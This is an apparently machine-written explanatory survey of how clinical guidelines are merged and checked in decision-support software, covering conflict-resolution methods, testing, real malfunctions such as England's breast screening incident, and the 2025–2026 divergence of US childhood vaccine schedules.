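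Putting the patient's preference before the doctor's concerns can lead to a troubling recommendation. In one example, a patient who already has gastrointestinal bleeding insists on aspirin, the only drug available, and the method recommends it. The doctor's concern about bleeding would determine the recommendation only if the patient had no preference.

Patients can refuse a treatment, but clinicians don't have to provide one they believe is harmful on request. The method treats "I don't want this drug" and "I insist on this drug" as the same kind of preference. A safer version would remove plans the clinician considers unacceptable before applying any preferences. The patient could then choose among the rest or refuse them all.

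ROAD2H put this kind of reasoning into a commercial record system at a Serbian hospital, for patients with COPD who might also have heart or kidney disease. Domínguez and colleagues planned to test it in a clinic, but the COVID-19 pandemic prevented this. Instead, five lung specialists each worked through 20 simulated patients, producing 99 records.

According to the abstract, the specialists accepted the software's rating of the disease in 97% of cases and one of its proposed care plans in 98%. In the detailed results, they rejected every care plan in 1% of cases, and in another 27% they found a plan satisfactory only after removing recommendations that the team had mistranslated into Serbian.

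Matching the specialists' choice with "one of its proposed plans" is an easy standard for the software to meet. When it ranked possible drug treatments, the specialists chose its top suggestion in 31% of cases, its second in 33% and its third in 24%. Watson for Oncology's lists also usually included the doctor's choice, but often not in first place.

The specialists also chose the care plan at the top of the screen in 72% of cases, although the software hadn't ranked the plans. In Domínguez and colleagues' example, the top plan contained the drug that the doctor had already selected, a beta-agonist. Beta-agonists can disturb the heart's rhythm, and the patient had cardiovascular disease. The plan left this conflict unresolved, and the software attached the warning to an alternative plan without the drug. Some of the high agreement may therefore show only that doctors agreed with their own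 earlier choices.

To keep the screen simple, the company that supplied the record system also left patients' preferences and treatment goals out of the test, although using them is what distinguishes this method from the others. All the conflicts came from a single COPD guideline, which contains warnings about other diseases, so the test didn't involve two guidelines from different panels. The test showed that the software could run inside a real record system and produce plausible plans, but whether argumentation settles conflicts between guidelines well is still unknown.

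### Comparing the methods

Each research group had chosen its own cases, which made the methods hard to compare. Van Woensel, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *A community-of-practice-based evaluation methodology for knowledge intensive computational methods*, asked groups to apply their systems to a shared set of cases. Six groups submitted detailed reports, but only two of the cases had solutions from all six. Van Woensel and colleagues compared how the methods are built, how they involve people, and how they detect harmful interactions and represent strategies for managing them. They concluded that the methods had different strengths and weaknesses and that none was comprehensive.

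This conclusion is more believable because some of the researchers developed several of the methods. They wanted to understand how the systems work and didn't score them, so the comparison doesn't show which one gives the best advice. But the cases are public, so developers can test a new system on the same patients.

Few such systems seem to have reached patients. Bochtler and Houta (2026), in *eHealth Approaches to Multimorbidity Management*, looked for digital tools that explicitly deal with interactions between diseases. From 1,660 records they found 11 studies of seven projects, and none is a method described above. The projects often combined data from several diseases on one screen but rarely reconciled competing recommendations systematically. One calculated an overall risk score and left any conflicts between treatments to the clinicians.

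Only two of the studies had control groups. In the mAFA-II trial, an app for patients with atrial fibrillation reduced adverse events. The system tested in the other trial, mWellcare, had no significant effect. The mAFA-II app supported a whole programme of care, including anticoagulation, symptom control and the treatment of other diseases, so its success can't be credited to conflict resolution alone.

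The review probably misses some relevant work, because Bochtler and Houta stopped searching in May 2024, used two databases of medical and nursing research, and excluded purely technical studies. But that last exclusion would mainly affect prototypes. If hospitals had been using mitigation software routinely for years, a search of the medical literature would probably have found some sign of it.

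### Who writes the fixes

All of these methods depend on knowledge that people have to add to the guidelines:

| Method | What people must supply |
|---|---|
| Constraint solving and first-order logic | Dangerous combinations and the changes that resolve them |
| MitPlan | The same, plus durations, costs and penalties |
| Merging during treatment | Policies for each conflict and the longest safe delays |
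| GoCom | The goals and physical effects of each treatment |
| Argumentation | Effects of treatments, patients' preferences and the order of goals |

GoCom requires the least new medical judgement because it looks for alternatives inside the guidelines. The revision operators require the most, because a change such as replacing aspirin with clopidogrel for patients with an ulcer is in effect a new recommendation for people with two diseases. A panel would normally review the evidence before issuing such a recommendation, but an operator may come from a textbook, a database or a few doctors on the project. For example, emergency physicians on the research team helped to develop the vein filter case.

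Some of Wilk's operators apply to patients with any disease, so a team can write them once and reuse them in many merges. This saves a lot of work, but a mistake in one affects every merge that uses it.

*Clinical Decision Support Systems for Comorbidity* (Fan, Lin and Tang, 2017) relies on a few physicians to identify the dangerous combinations by hand. When the system can't resolve a conflict, it passes the case to a doctor and stores the doctor's solution for future use. This captures knowledge that would otherwise be lost. But a doctor may choose a drug for one frail patient on a busy night without meaning it as a rule for everyone with the same two diseases. Without a review, the system could turn the habits of a few people into general policy, much as Watson did with the preferences of one hospital.

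Fixes also go out of date. *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation* (2025), which tests language-model agents on conflicts of this kind, includes the case of a 76-year-old woman with an ulcer, a TIA and osteoporosis. The benchmark's preferred answer is to replace aspirin with clopidogrel and stop the proton pump inhibitor, because proton pump inhibitors can worsen osteoporosis. The researchers also accepted answers that kept the proton pump inhibitor, because current guidelines recommend continuing it. A system that had stored the preferred answer as an operator would still stop the drug.

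A team should therefore treat each operator as a recommendation in its own right, with a source, a strength, a date and the name of the person who approved it. The best sources are guidelines for combinations of diseases, such as those Wang and colleagues collected. If no such guideline exists, the team can ask specialists from both fields to approve the operator together. If the operator's only source is "expert opinion", the doctor who sees the proposed plan should know that.

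### When to leave the conflict to the clinician

The developers of these methods expect a doctor to make the final decision. Wilk's group calls its algorithm "an alerting tool to support a physician". *Automatic Mitigation of Adverse Interactions in Pairs of Clinical Practice Guidelines*, a working paper on the same method, says that the software reports, with the plan, the source of the conflict and the operator that resolved it. A doctor can then disagree with the operator without having to work out why the plan contains clopidogrel.

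The system can reasonably propose a single solution when the relevant facts are in the record, the substitute is well established, and the doctor can easily reverse the change. Lowering a thiazide dose for a patient with diabetes is a good candidate. If the dose turns out to be too low, the next blood pressure reading will show it.

If a missing fact would change the answer, the system should ask for it. In the ulcer case, one question about the risk of stroke would settle which TIA path applies and be more useful than a ranked list of four plans.

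Some conflicts should stay open even when the patient's record is complete. One patient with an ulcer may fear a disabling stroke most, while another has nearly died from a bleed and would accept a higher risk of stroke to avoid another bleed. No operator can encode that judgement, and a general setting for "patient preference" is a poor substitute for asking the patient. The system can show both recommendations, what each is meant to prevent and which alternatives are available. It should also avoid suggesting a ranking that nobody intended, since most of the doctors in the ROAD2H test took the plan at the top.

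The system also needs to tell the doctor when the solver fails and show which rules caused the failure. Otherwise the doctor may take an empty screen to mean that there is no conflict. For the patient with the clot, showing the rule "no anticoagulant during hypertensive urgency" is more helpful than a message that two guidelines are incompatible.

However, a system that left every conflict open would soon be useless, because doctors who see too many warnings start to ignore them. One of the ROAD2H specialists asked for "as few unnecessary pop-ups and additional questions as possible". In an emergency, the system should fall back on the default the team agreed in advance and let the doctor override it.

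When a doctor settles an open conflict, the system can save the decision and the reason, but shouldn't apply it to other patients yet. If several doctors independently make the same choice for similar patients, specialists can review the cases and decide whether to turn the choice into an operator. If the doctors keep making different choices, the conflict probably depends on something the record doesn't contain, and the system should continue to ask.

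## Testing, running and updating the merged specification

A merged specification can contain a serious mistake and still pass every test written for the separate guidelines. For example, one rule recommends SGLT2 inhibitors for certain patients with diabetes and kidney disease, and another rules them out in symptomatic low blood pressure. If the team decides that the second rule prevails but a programmer reverses the priority, a patient with diabetes, kidney disease and normal blood pressure still gets the drug, and a patient with only low blood pressure still doesn't. The answer is wrong only for a patient who meets the conditions of both rules, and neither panel's test cases are likely to include one. Even a formal proof about the rules wouldn't cover the hospital's data, so the team has to run the whole system on test patients.

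### Where test cases come from

The simplest test is to have a clinician work through a set of patient cases by hand and compare the answers with the software's. *Offline testing of the ATHENA Hypertension decision support system knowledge base* describes such a test of ATHENA-HTN, a relative of the VA's opioid system. A physician chose drugs for 100 cases, and the comparison revealed 19 discrepancies.

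This physician worked from both the guidelines and a description of the encoded rules, which is a good way to catch programming errors. But if the description misstated a guideline, the physician and the software could agree on the same wrong answer. A clinician who has seen only the guidelines and the team's decisions about conflicts is a better judge of a merge.

A hundred test cases can also leave most combinations of output untested. *Test Case Selection in Pre-Deployment Testing of Complex Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports a later test of ATHENA-HTN, after it was updated to newer guidelines. The encoding had 26 decision points and 3,120 possible combinations of output. The 100 cases followed every major pathway but produced only 1% of the combinations, or about 31, so many cases must have produced the same one. Many of the untested combinations may be rare or harmless, but mistakes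 in a merge tend to occur in the combinations.

Software can generate many more test cases. T/Gen builds them from combinations of clinical conditions, and its developers tried it on five pilot guidelines. *Use of the C4.5 machine learning algorithm* (2013) proposes running a decision support system on an exhaustive set of inputs and having a learning algorithm summarise the outputs as a decision tree. A clinician can then compare one tree with the guideline instead of reading thousands of cases.

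Exhaustive testing soon becomes impractical, though, for the same reason that decision tables do. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 possible patients, but six well-chosen patients are enough to cover every pair of values. Testing pairs will miss conflicts that need three rules, like the invented one over arthritis, kidney disease and falls, so the team should test larger combinations for the most dangerous drugs.

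A generator produces test patients, but the team has to get the correct treatment for each one from another source. *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, a plan for testing Watson for Oncology, takes the expected answers from published decision trees for the Dutch colorectal cancer guideline. A newly merged specification has no published decision tree. The team can reuse published answers where the source guidelines agree, so its clinicians can concentrate on patients for whom the guidelines disagree.

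### Tests that can catch a wrong merge

The search for conflicts has already produced many of the test patients the team needs. For each overlap conflict, the team can save the solver's three example patients as tests. If clinicians settled 30 pairs of rules with one decision, each pair still needs its own test, because a programmer may have applied the decision to only 29 of them.

Tests also need values on both sides of every threshold. The patients below all have type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease, and the recommending rule covers filtration rates between 30 and 45. The expected results assume that the team gave priority to the contraindication.

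| Filtration rate | Symptomatic hypotension | Expected result | Source of the expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | No | Rule doesn't apply | Recommending guideline |
| 44 | No | Recommend the drug | Recommending guideline |
| 31 | No | Recommend the drug | Recommending guideline |
| 29 | No | Rule doesn't apply | Recommending guideline |
| 40 | Yes | Withhold the drug | Team's decision on this conflict |
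| 40 | Not recorded | Ask the clinician | Team's policy on missing facts |

The table has no patient at exactly 30 or 45, because "between 30 and 45" doesn't make clear whether the rule includes those values. Whoever writes those two tests will have to ask the panel.

Testing values near a threshold can catch errors that typical values miss. Under the Watson plan, the testers would pick three ages to represent relatively young, average and older patients, such as 40, 60 and 85. The CHADS2 stroke score adds a point from the age of 75. If an encoder wrote "over 75" instead of "75 or over", a patient aged exactly 75 would get the wrong score, but tests at those three ages would not reveal the error.

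Small differences at a threshold can also be deliberate. The ICE Workgroup's *Hib Vaccine Group* describes one in ICE, a vaccine rule engine. A child who reaches a certain age may be able to skip a dose of the vaccine against *Haemophilus influenzae* type b. The CDC's rules allow a four-day grace period around that age, but ICE allows none, because its developers didn't want leniency about dates to reduce the number of doses. A test patient two days short of the age could therefore have two defensible expected answers, and a tester who doesn't know which rules the expected answer came from could wrongly report the difference as a bug.

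Each expected answer should cite its source, whether a page in a guideline or a decision by the team. This discourages people from running the software and saving whatever it recommends as the expected answer. Tests made that way will catch later changes, but any mistake already in the merge will pass.

### Testing the tests, and repeating them

A team can check whether its tests are good enough by deliberately introducing errors into the rules and seeing whether the tests detect them, a method programmers call mutation testing. *Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* (2024) applies it to a cancer registry's rules, using eight kinds of alteration to produce 2,279 altered rules. The same researchers had earlier found that a general-purpose testing tool had difficulty reaching specific medical rules. Test cases written by people can also miss rules, as the patient descriptions in the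 test by Gupta and colleagues did.

The most useful way to alter a merged specification is to reverse the decision on one settled conflict at a time and rerun all the tests. At least one test should fail. If none does, the tests don't cover that decision, and the team has found the gap without taking up a clinician's time.

The team should also rerun the full set of tests after every change, including those for rules that nobody meant to touch. This practice is called regression testing. After a guideline update, some tests should fail because the right answer has changed. For example, when a new edition of a heart failure guideline drops the prohibition on beta-blockers, every test whose expected answer is to withhold them is out of date. The team can use each test's named source to distinguish these failures from accidental ones. If staff replace every old expected answer with the new output,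 they will also record accidental changes as correct.

### Four malfunctions at a Boston hospital

Testing before release can't prevent every later failure. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital. They estimated the number of missing or surplus alerts by modelling the normal daily count and comparing it with the actual count.

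The first alert reminded doctors to order a yearly thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued, but patients who started later never triggered one. The number of alerts fell so gradually that nobody noticed until February 2013, when one of the researchers happened to demonstrate the alert on test patients and it didn't appear. The hospital fixed the rule the next day, after an estimated 9,774 missed alerts.

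The team then plotted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts and found that one, for lead testing in two-year-olds, had stopped for 850 days. Someone had apparently added conditions on gender and smoking status by accident, without filling in the values to match. The software treated both conditions as false, which stopped the alert. Someone had already removed them by the time the researchers found the gap. Neither change was in the manual log, and the automatic log was faulty, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to trace them. They estimated 176,708 missed alerts, though one child could account for several.

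The other two failures produced too many alerts. A software upgrade that programmers considered harmless led to about 859,000 extra reminders within days, including a suggestion that a healthy two-month-old boy have a mammogram. Users reported the problem at once. In the last case, a server restart caused an outside drug database to stop classifying any drug as an antiplatelet. For 19 days, doctors received reminders to prescribe drugs such as aspirin to heart patients who already took them. Users complained almost immediately, but finding the cause took weeks.

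Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of clinical software at US hospitals. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction and 11 saw four or more a year. Upgrades and changes to codes or data fields were the most common causes, with 18 mentions each. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users and only nine from ongoing testing. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and people who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to answer. Still, relying so heavily on users is worrying, because doctors who would easily notice a ridiculous alert have no way to see that one is missing.

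Later work suggests that the hospital wasn't unusual. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found similar patterns across organisations and record systems. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) reported nine cases involving how a patient takes a drug. A common cause was a list that included routes by which the drug doesn't act on the whole body, so a rule meant for tablets, for instance, might respond to a skin cream.

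### Rules without the data they need

STOPP, the Screening Tool of Older People's Prescriptions, lists prescriptions that are potentially inappropriate for people aged 65 and over. *Applying STOPP Guidelines in Primary Care Through Electronic Medical Record Decision Support* (Price, Davies and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of it in eight Canadian practices with 28 physicians. The researchers encoded 40 of the 65 rules in STOPP's first version. They dropped some because the software couldn't handle dose thresholds or work out how long a patient had taken a drug across several prescriptions. Other rules needed data that the software couldn't reach, and a few were no longer in the second version of STOPP, which came out shortly before the trial.

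The alerts had no measurable effect. Over 16 weeks, the rate of inappropriate prescriptions went from 4.0% to 4.1% in practices with the alerts and from 2.6% to 2.7% in those without. The trial was smaller than the 12 practices per group the researchers had wanted. The starting rates were also suspiciously low, because earlier studies had led the team to expect about 20%.

Incomplete records were probably the reason. More than 92% of patients had no coded diagnosis on their problem list. Fewer than a quarter of patients taking levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, had an underactive thyroid listed, and only about one in ten patients taking gout drugs had gout listed. A rule that depended on either diagnosis being listed would have missed most of the patients it was written for.

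The researchers generated the alerts and the measure of success from the same logic files. This kept the two consistent, but a missing diagnosis could keep both from detecting a bad prescription. Without the extra checks on data quality, the low rates might have looked like careful prescribing. The physicians interviewed afterwards were mostly unaware of the gaps.

Tests on invented patients would not have revealed the problem, because invented patients have complete records. Before release, a team should also run its specification on past patient records, without showing anyone the advice, and count how often each rule applies. If a rule for a common disease almost never applies, the records probably lack the data it needs.

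The screen design may also have contributed. The alerts appeared near the bottom of the patient's chart, away from the page where doctors wrote prescriptions. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal analysis of harm from such systems, distinguishes errors that a poor interface encourages from errors in the system itself. The STOPP trial seems to have had both kinds of problem, so its result is weak evidence of whether the rules were good.

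### A rule too broad to encode

An alert at four children's clinics in New York had a different problem. It combined a ready-made engine for routine vaccines with local rules for the extra vaccines that the CDC recommended for children with chronic conditions. The researchers switched it on and off in three-month phases from June 2017 to June 2018.

The alert helped slightly with the main series of early childhood vaccines. Clinicians gave the vaccines that were due at 54.0% of visits with the alert on and 50.3% with it off. The alert showed no benefit for the 299 children who needed an additional pneumococcal vaccine, of whom 23.6% were up to date with the alert on and 24.5% with it off. With so few children, the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

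The CDC had described some of the conditions in broad terms such as "liver disease", and the engine had no list of diagnosis codes for them, so the researchers made their own. Because clinicians coded the same condition in different ways, the list had to include general codes, which also covered children who didn't need the vaccine. The alert therefore included a prompt for the doctor to check whether the child needed it. But the alert linked to the CDC's overall advice without naming the condition that had triggered the alert, so checking took effort.

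In a survey, 45% of the clinicians and nurses who responded had encountered at least one problem with the alert, and 21% questioned its accuracy. But users reported only a handful of supposed errors to the researchers, and the alert was correct each time. User reports are essential, but the team has to investigate each one before changing a rule.

### The breast screening incident in England

On 2 May 2018, the Health Secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told Parliament that a "computer algorithm failure" had affected England's breast screening programme since 2009. He estimated that 450,000 women aged 68 to 71 had not received their final invitation, according to Parallel Parliament (2018), a site that republishes parliamentary records. He also said that day that between 135 and 270 women might have had their lives shortened, as quoted in Healthcare IT News' *IT error wrongly attributed to breast screening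 incident in England, review finds*.

The Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) found that the system had worked broadly as its designers intended in the 1980s, with no large-scale software failure. It selected women by year of birth and sent each woman her last invitation in the calendar year she turned 68, 69 or 70. But in November 2013, officials issued a service specification that called for screening women every 36 months "until they reach the age of 71". From then on, the upper age limits in the specification and the software differed by up to a year.

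For example, a local service might have invited a woman born in November 1946 in March 2014, when she was 67. Her next screening would have been due in March 2017, when she was 70, and the specification entitled her to it. The software would have left her out because she would turn 71 later that year. The standard letter matched the software rather than the specification. It told women not to expect an automatic invitation if they would be 70 or over in three years' time.

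Since 1988, no document had defined exactly when screening should stop. The officials who drafted the specification's 2013 wording apparently wanted to clear this up, but they chose a definition that the software had never followed. The review found no sign that anyone intended to change the policy, and none of the three organisations involved could explain how the document was approved. Accounts also differ on who wrote it. The trial team at the University of Oxford attributes the wording to Public Health England, while both official reviews say that the Department of Health led the work.

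The mismatch went unnoticed for about four years. Public Health England's *Internal PHE investigation into the national breast screening incident of 2018* (2018) reports that from 2016 a new IT system made women's ages at invitation easier to see. Staff ordered an analysis in October 2017, and by January 2018 it showed that some women weren't being screened in the three years before their 71st birthday.

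Investigators first blamed AgeX, a trial of screening for women slightly outside the usual age range. Its code ran in 67 of the 80 local services. The code wasn't the main cause, but it blocked a safety check meant to catch women who were due another invitation. The trial code and the safety check each worked as designed and clashed only for women to whom both applied, like two guidelines with an overlap conflict.

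The estimate of how many women had missed a screening changed dramatically:

| Source | Women affected | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt, May 2018 | About 450,000 | The 2013 age limit, applied back to 2009 |
| Public Health England, December 2018 | Over 120,000 | Women not offered the final screening that the specification required from November 2013 |
| Independent review, December 2018 | About 5,000 | Women who should have had an invitation under the programme's established practice |

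The first figure was too high because the 2013 specification couldn't have created an entitlement in 2009. The other two differ on whether the newer document overrode long-standing practice, which the review accepts is debatable. If it did, more than 120,000 women missed a screening they were due; otherwise, most of them missed nothing. The 5,000 missed out mainly through errors in using the awkward software. For example, staff had to enter the same selection criteria into two systems, and only the second entry determined whom the programme invited.

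The government later accepted all the review's recommendations. According to Parallel Parliament's *Independent Breast Screening Review Recommendations Debate* (2019), the government kept the limit at 70 years and 364 days while it waited for expert advice, so the written specification temporarily took precedence over the software. The woman born in November 1946 would have been a good test case in 2013. Working out her last invitation from both the specification and the software would have revealed the problem before it affected any invitations.

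### Where the failures began

| Failure | Step | Time before anyone noticed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amiodarone alert | Update: a drug code changed | Over three years | Chance demonstration |
| Lead-testing alert | Update: accidental edit | Over three years | Graph of alert counts |
| Surplus reminders | Update: software upgrade | Almost none | Users |
| Antiplatelet alert | Data: drug database failed | Almost none | Users |
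| STOPP alerts | Data: diagnoses missing | Unknown | Checks during the trial |
| Chronic-conditions alert | Source and translation: broad categories | Unknown | Trial and survey |
| Screening age limit | Source, then update: unclear age, then new wording | About four years | Data analysis |
| Screening safety check | Merge: clash with trial code | Unknown | Investigation |

Updates account for the most cases, but these cases can't show how common each kind of failure is. Three of the cases come from one hospital's update process, and the table can include only failures that somebody found. Mistakes in a merge may be under-represented because they affect fewer patients and often leave no visible trace. If the software wrongly gives one guideline priority, for example, the doctor sees a recommendation that looks ordinary.

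Users noticed surplus alerts almost immediately, while missing alerts and invitations went unnoticed for years. A team should therefore monitor how often each rule fires each day. To detect gradual failures, it also needs a second number for comparison, such as the pharmacy's count of patients on amiodarone, which would have stayed steady while the alerts declined. For a merged specification, the team should also count how often each conflict decision applies, because a sudden drop to zero for a common pair of diseases probably means something has broken.

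### Making changes safely

Each rule and each conflict decision needs a record that staff can find without restoring backup tapes. For the SGLT2 conflict, it might look like this:

```
DECISION    withhold SGLT2 inhibitor in symptomatic hypotension
OWNER       [name and deputy]
VERSION     3 (replaces 2; reason for change: [text])
EFFECTIVE   from [date]; applies to new and repeat prescriptions
SOURCES     [guideline A, edition, page]; [guideline B, edition, page]
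DEPENDS ON  drug list "SGLT2 inhibitors"; definition of hypotension
USED BY     [other rules and decisions]; tests 204 to 209
```

The owner is a named person who approves changes and answers questions about them. In England, three organisations shared responsibility for screening, and nobody checked the new age limit against the software. The owner shouldn't be the only tester. Wright and colleagues recommend that someone other than the person who built a rule test it.

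The software should assign version numbers and log every edit automatically, because people forget to fill in manual logs. It should also keep old versions runnable, so that if a doctor asks why a patient got certain advice last spring, the team can reproduce that advice.

An effective date prevents staff from judging old decisions by new rules, as officials did when they applied the 2013 age limit to women screened in 2009. The specification should also cover what happens to patients in the middle of treatment, because a new threshold for starting a drug doesn't necessarily mean that everyone below it should stop.

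The list of dependent rules would have been the best protection against the amiodarone failure, because the system could have listed every rule that used code 40 before anyone changed it to 7099. The list also has to cover outside services, such as the drug database that failed in Boston. Because a conflict decision depends on at least two guidelines, the decision should be reviewed when any of them changes.

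When a panel publishes a new edition, the owner first compares it with the old one, recommendation by recommendation. The team encodes the changes, rechecks that guideline on its own, and then searches for conflicts between each changed rule and every other rule. If 20 of 565 rules change, the software compares 11,090 pairs, instead of the 159,330 it would compare if the team started over.

The clinicians then review every decision that depended on a changed rule, including decisions about conflicts that no longer exist. If a panel withdraws a warning about a drug, patients may still be getting a second-best substitute needlessly because of an old decision. After that, the team runs all the tests, tries the new version on past records and looks at every patient whose advice has changed. These updates can be frequent, and the vaccine engine behind the New York alert needed seven in one year.

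Some changes can't wait for the full review. If a regulator withdraws a drug, the owner needs the power to act within hours, suspending the rules that recommend the drug and finishing the review afterwards. The software should show doctors that the rules are suspended and why.

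## A current case: US vaccine schedules after the CDC and the medical societies diverged

Updating a merged specification is fairly orderly when a single panel issues each guideline, one edition at a time. US childhood vaccine guidelines stopped working this way in 2025. The federal government and the country's main society of pediatricians had backed much the same schedule for decades, but by January 2026 they had published different ones. A judge then suspended the new federal version. Maintainers of vaccine software had to decide which schedule to encode, and no single body could decide for them.

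### An earlier split over measles

The two sides had disagreed before. In 1989 the US childhood schedule gained a second dose of measles vaccine, and Petry (1993), in *Immunization Controversies*, describes the argument over when to give it. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), the outside experts who advise the CDC, wanted children to have it when they entered kindergarten or first grade, and the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) agreed. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) wanted it at age 11 or 12, when children entered middle or junior high school.

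ACIP and the AAP agreed on the vaccine and the number of doses, but for about six years of each child's life they disagreed on whether the child was up to date. A seven-year-old with one dose was overdue under ACIP's schedule and on time under the AAP's. Petry argued that this split, along with inconsistent state school laws, had held back the whole measles strategy, and called for public and private bodies to merge their recommendations. Petry also wanted every record to include the exact vaccine and date so that doctors could reinterpret old doses when the advice changed, as vaccine software now does constantly.

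The merged schedule came soon afterwards, and the CDC has published a schedule for everyone up to 18 each year since 1995. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026), written for members of Congress, explains that until this year ACIP led the updates in consultation with federal officials and medical associations. For three decades, programmers could largely treat the CDC schedule as the only one they needed.

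### From the committee's text to software

ACIP writes for clinicians. Registries and health-record companies used to translate its text into rules mostly on their own, and CDC's *Clinical Decision Support for Immunization (CDSi)* acknowledges that the resulting programs often gave different answers, some of which surprised clinical experts. The CDSi project now does much of the translation once for everybody. It publishes three things:

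- The logic specification describes how a program should process any vaccine, using business rules and decision tables. It runs to 151 pages and last changed in December 2024.
- The supporting data holds the values for each vaccine, such as ages, numbers of doses and intervals. CDC staff update it much more often, most recently in October 2026.
- The test cases are example patients for checking a program's answers. One spreadsheet covers healthy children and adults, and another covers people whose medical conditions change the advice.

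A program that follows the specification does two jobs. It evaluates past doses, checking whether the patient had each one at a valid age and after a long enough gap. It then forecasts which doses come next and when. In simplified form, the division looks like this:

```
logic:   a dose counts if the child had reached [minimum age]
         and [minimum interval] had passed since the last dose
data:    measles, dose 2
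         minimum age        [A]
         minimum interval   [B]
         recommended age    [C]
```

Under this arrangement, the 1993 disagreement is only about the value of C, so a programmer could move the second dose from age 11 to age 5 without changing the logic.

According to *Importance of Clinical Decision Support (CDS)* (Coyle, 2026), ACIP usually develops a recommendation, the CDC publishes it in the schedule, and CDSi turns it into technical rules. Programmers then build the rules into health records and immunization registries, which are databases that collect each patient's vaccination records from different clinics. About 98% of US children under six had records in a registry in 2022, according to an archived summary of the specification, CDC's *Clinical Decision Support for Immunization (CDSI)*. A change to one CDC data file can therefore affect the advice doctors see for a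 very large number of children, as long as everyone downstream accepts the CDC as the source.

### How the schedules came apart

Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* (2026) and later news reports give the main dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May 2025 | Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announces that the CDC will stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for children and pregnant women. For children, the CDC's advice becomes a shared decision between family and doctor. |
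| 9 June 2025 | Kennedy removes all 17 members of ACIP. He later appoints new ones. |
| 18–19 September 2025 | The new ACIP recommends against the MMRV vaccine, which combines measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (chickenpox). |
| 4–5 December 2025 | ACIP makes hepatitis B vaccination a shared decision for infants unless the mother has tested positive. |
| 5 January 2026 | The CDC's acting director approves a new childhood schedule without going through ACIP. |
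| 26 January 2026 | The AAP publishes its own schedule. |
| 16 March 2026 | A federal judge in Massachusetts suspends the January schedule, the appointments of 13 ACIP members and the committee's votes after 11 June 2025. |
| 29 April 2026 | The government appeals. |
| 10 August 2026 | President Trump signs an executive order calling for fewer routine childhood vaccines. |
| 6 October 2026 | The appeals court hears the case. |

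In the January schedule, federal officials changed rotavirus and influenza vaccination from a recommendation for all children to a shared decision between families and doctors. They kept the full recommendation for hepatitis A and meningococcal ACWY vaccines only for children at high risk and made vaccination a shared decision for other children. They cut the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine from two or three doses to one. They kept the 2025 changes to hepatitis B and COVID-19 vaccination and removed no vaccine from the schedule.

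The officials also moved protection against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) from "all children" to "high-risk", but the same infants were supposed to get it as before. Mosbergen (2026), in *What Trump’s Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines*, reports that the number of routine vaccinations fell from 17 to 11, and RSV is one of the six that dropped out. Comparing the schedules by counting routine vaccines would therefore slightly overstate the change.

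The AAP kept its broader recommendations. Its schedule covers about 18 diseases, including all those that federal officials had moved out of the routine group. Twelve medical and health organizations endorsed it, according to Parker (2026) in *WashU Expert*.

Most of the January changes concern how strongly to recommend a vaccine. A family that discusses the flu vaccine with a doctor and accepts it has followed both schedules, so under Xie and Du's definitions the two rules disagree without conflicting. The vote on MMRV created a direct conflict, because the CDC had preferred the combined vaccine in certain situations and the new committee recommended against using it. HPV is also hard to reconcile, because a program has to decide whether one dose completes the series, and it does under one schedule but not the other.

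### What each side argues

Federal officials published an assessment supporting the January schedule. They compared the US with other developed countries and found general support abroad for vaccines against 10 diseases. The schedule kept those vaccines routine. The officials argued that making more of the other vaccines a matter for discussion would strengthen informed consent and could help restore trust in vaccines. They also argued that manufacturers have too little incentive to study harms and that the risks are often poorly understood. They cited the recommendation in a 2013 Institute of Medicine report for more research on the safety of the vaccine schedule as a whole.

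The AAP's president, Andrew Racine, said in August that there was "no new evidence to justify significant changes to childhood immunization guidance". Medical organizations also say the changes could leave children exposed to preventable diseases. The Congressional Research Service notes that the federal assessment doesn't explain how officials chose the peer countries and contains limited information about how common the diseases are in the United States. ACIP had traditionally relied on such US evidence. Part of the dispute is therefore about how much other countries' choices should influence the US schedule, and further vaccine trials are unlikely to settle that.

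The court case is mainly about procedure. Georgetown Litigation Tracker's *American Academy of Pediatrics et al. v. Kennedy et al* summarises the claim that health agencies skipped required steps and acted arbitrarily. Georgetown CCF's *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee* (2026) explains that the judge found the AAP and the other plaintiffs likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. In *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026), the government's lawyers, Woodward and Zorn, objected that a single judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system".

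At the October hearing, Zorn asked the judges to lift the order on the appointments so that Kennedy could re-form ACIP. Raymond's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reports his argument that the committee couldn't meet because the court might block any new members too. Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reports that one of the judges said he couldn't tell what authority the original order rested on. A government victory would let a new committee vote on the schedule again, but it wouldn't show which schedule is better for children.

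The judge's order removed most of the practical difference between the two schedules by largely restoring the federal recommendations of January 2025, which were close to the AAP's. The main exception is COVID-19, because the May 2025 change remains in force. The AAP recommends the vaccine for all children aged 6 to 23 months, while the CDC leaves it to a shared decision.

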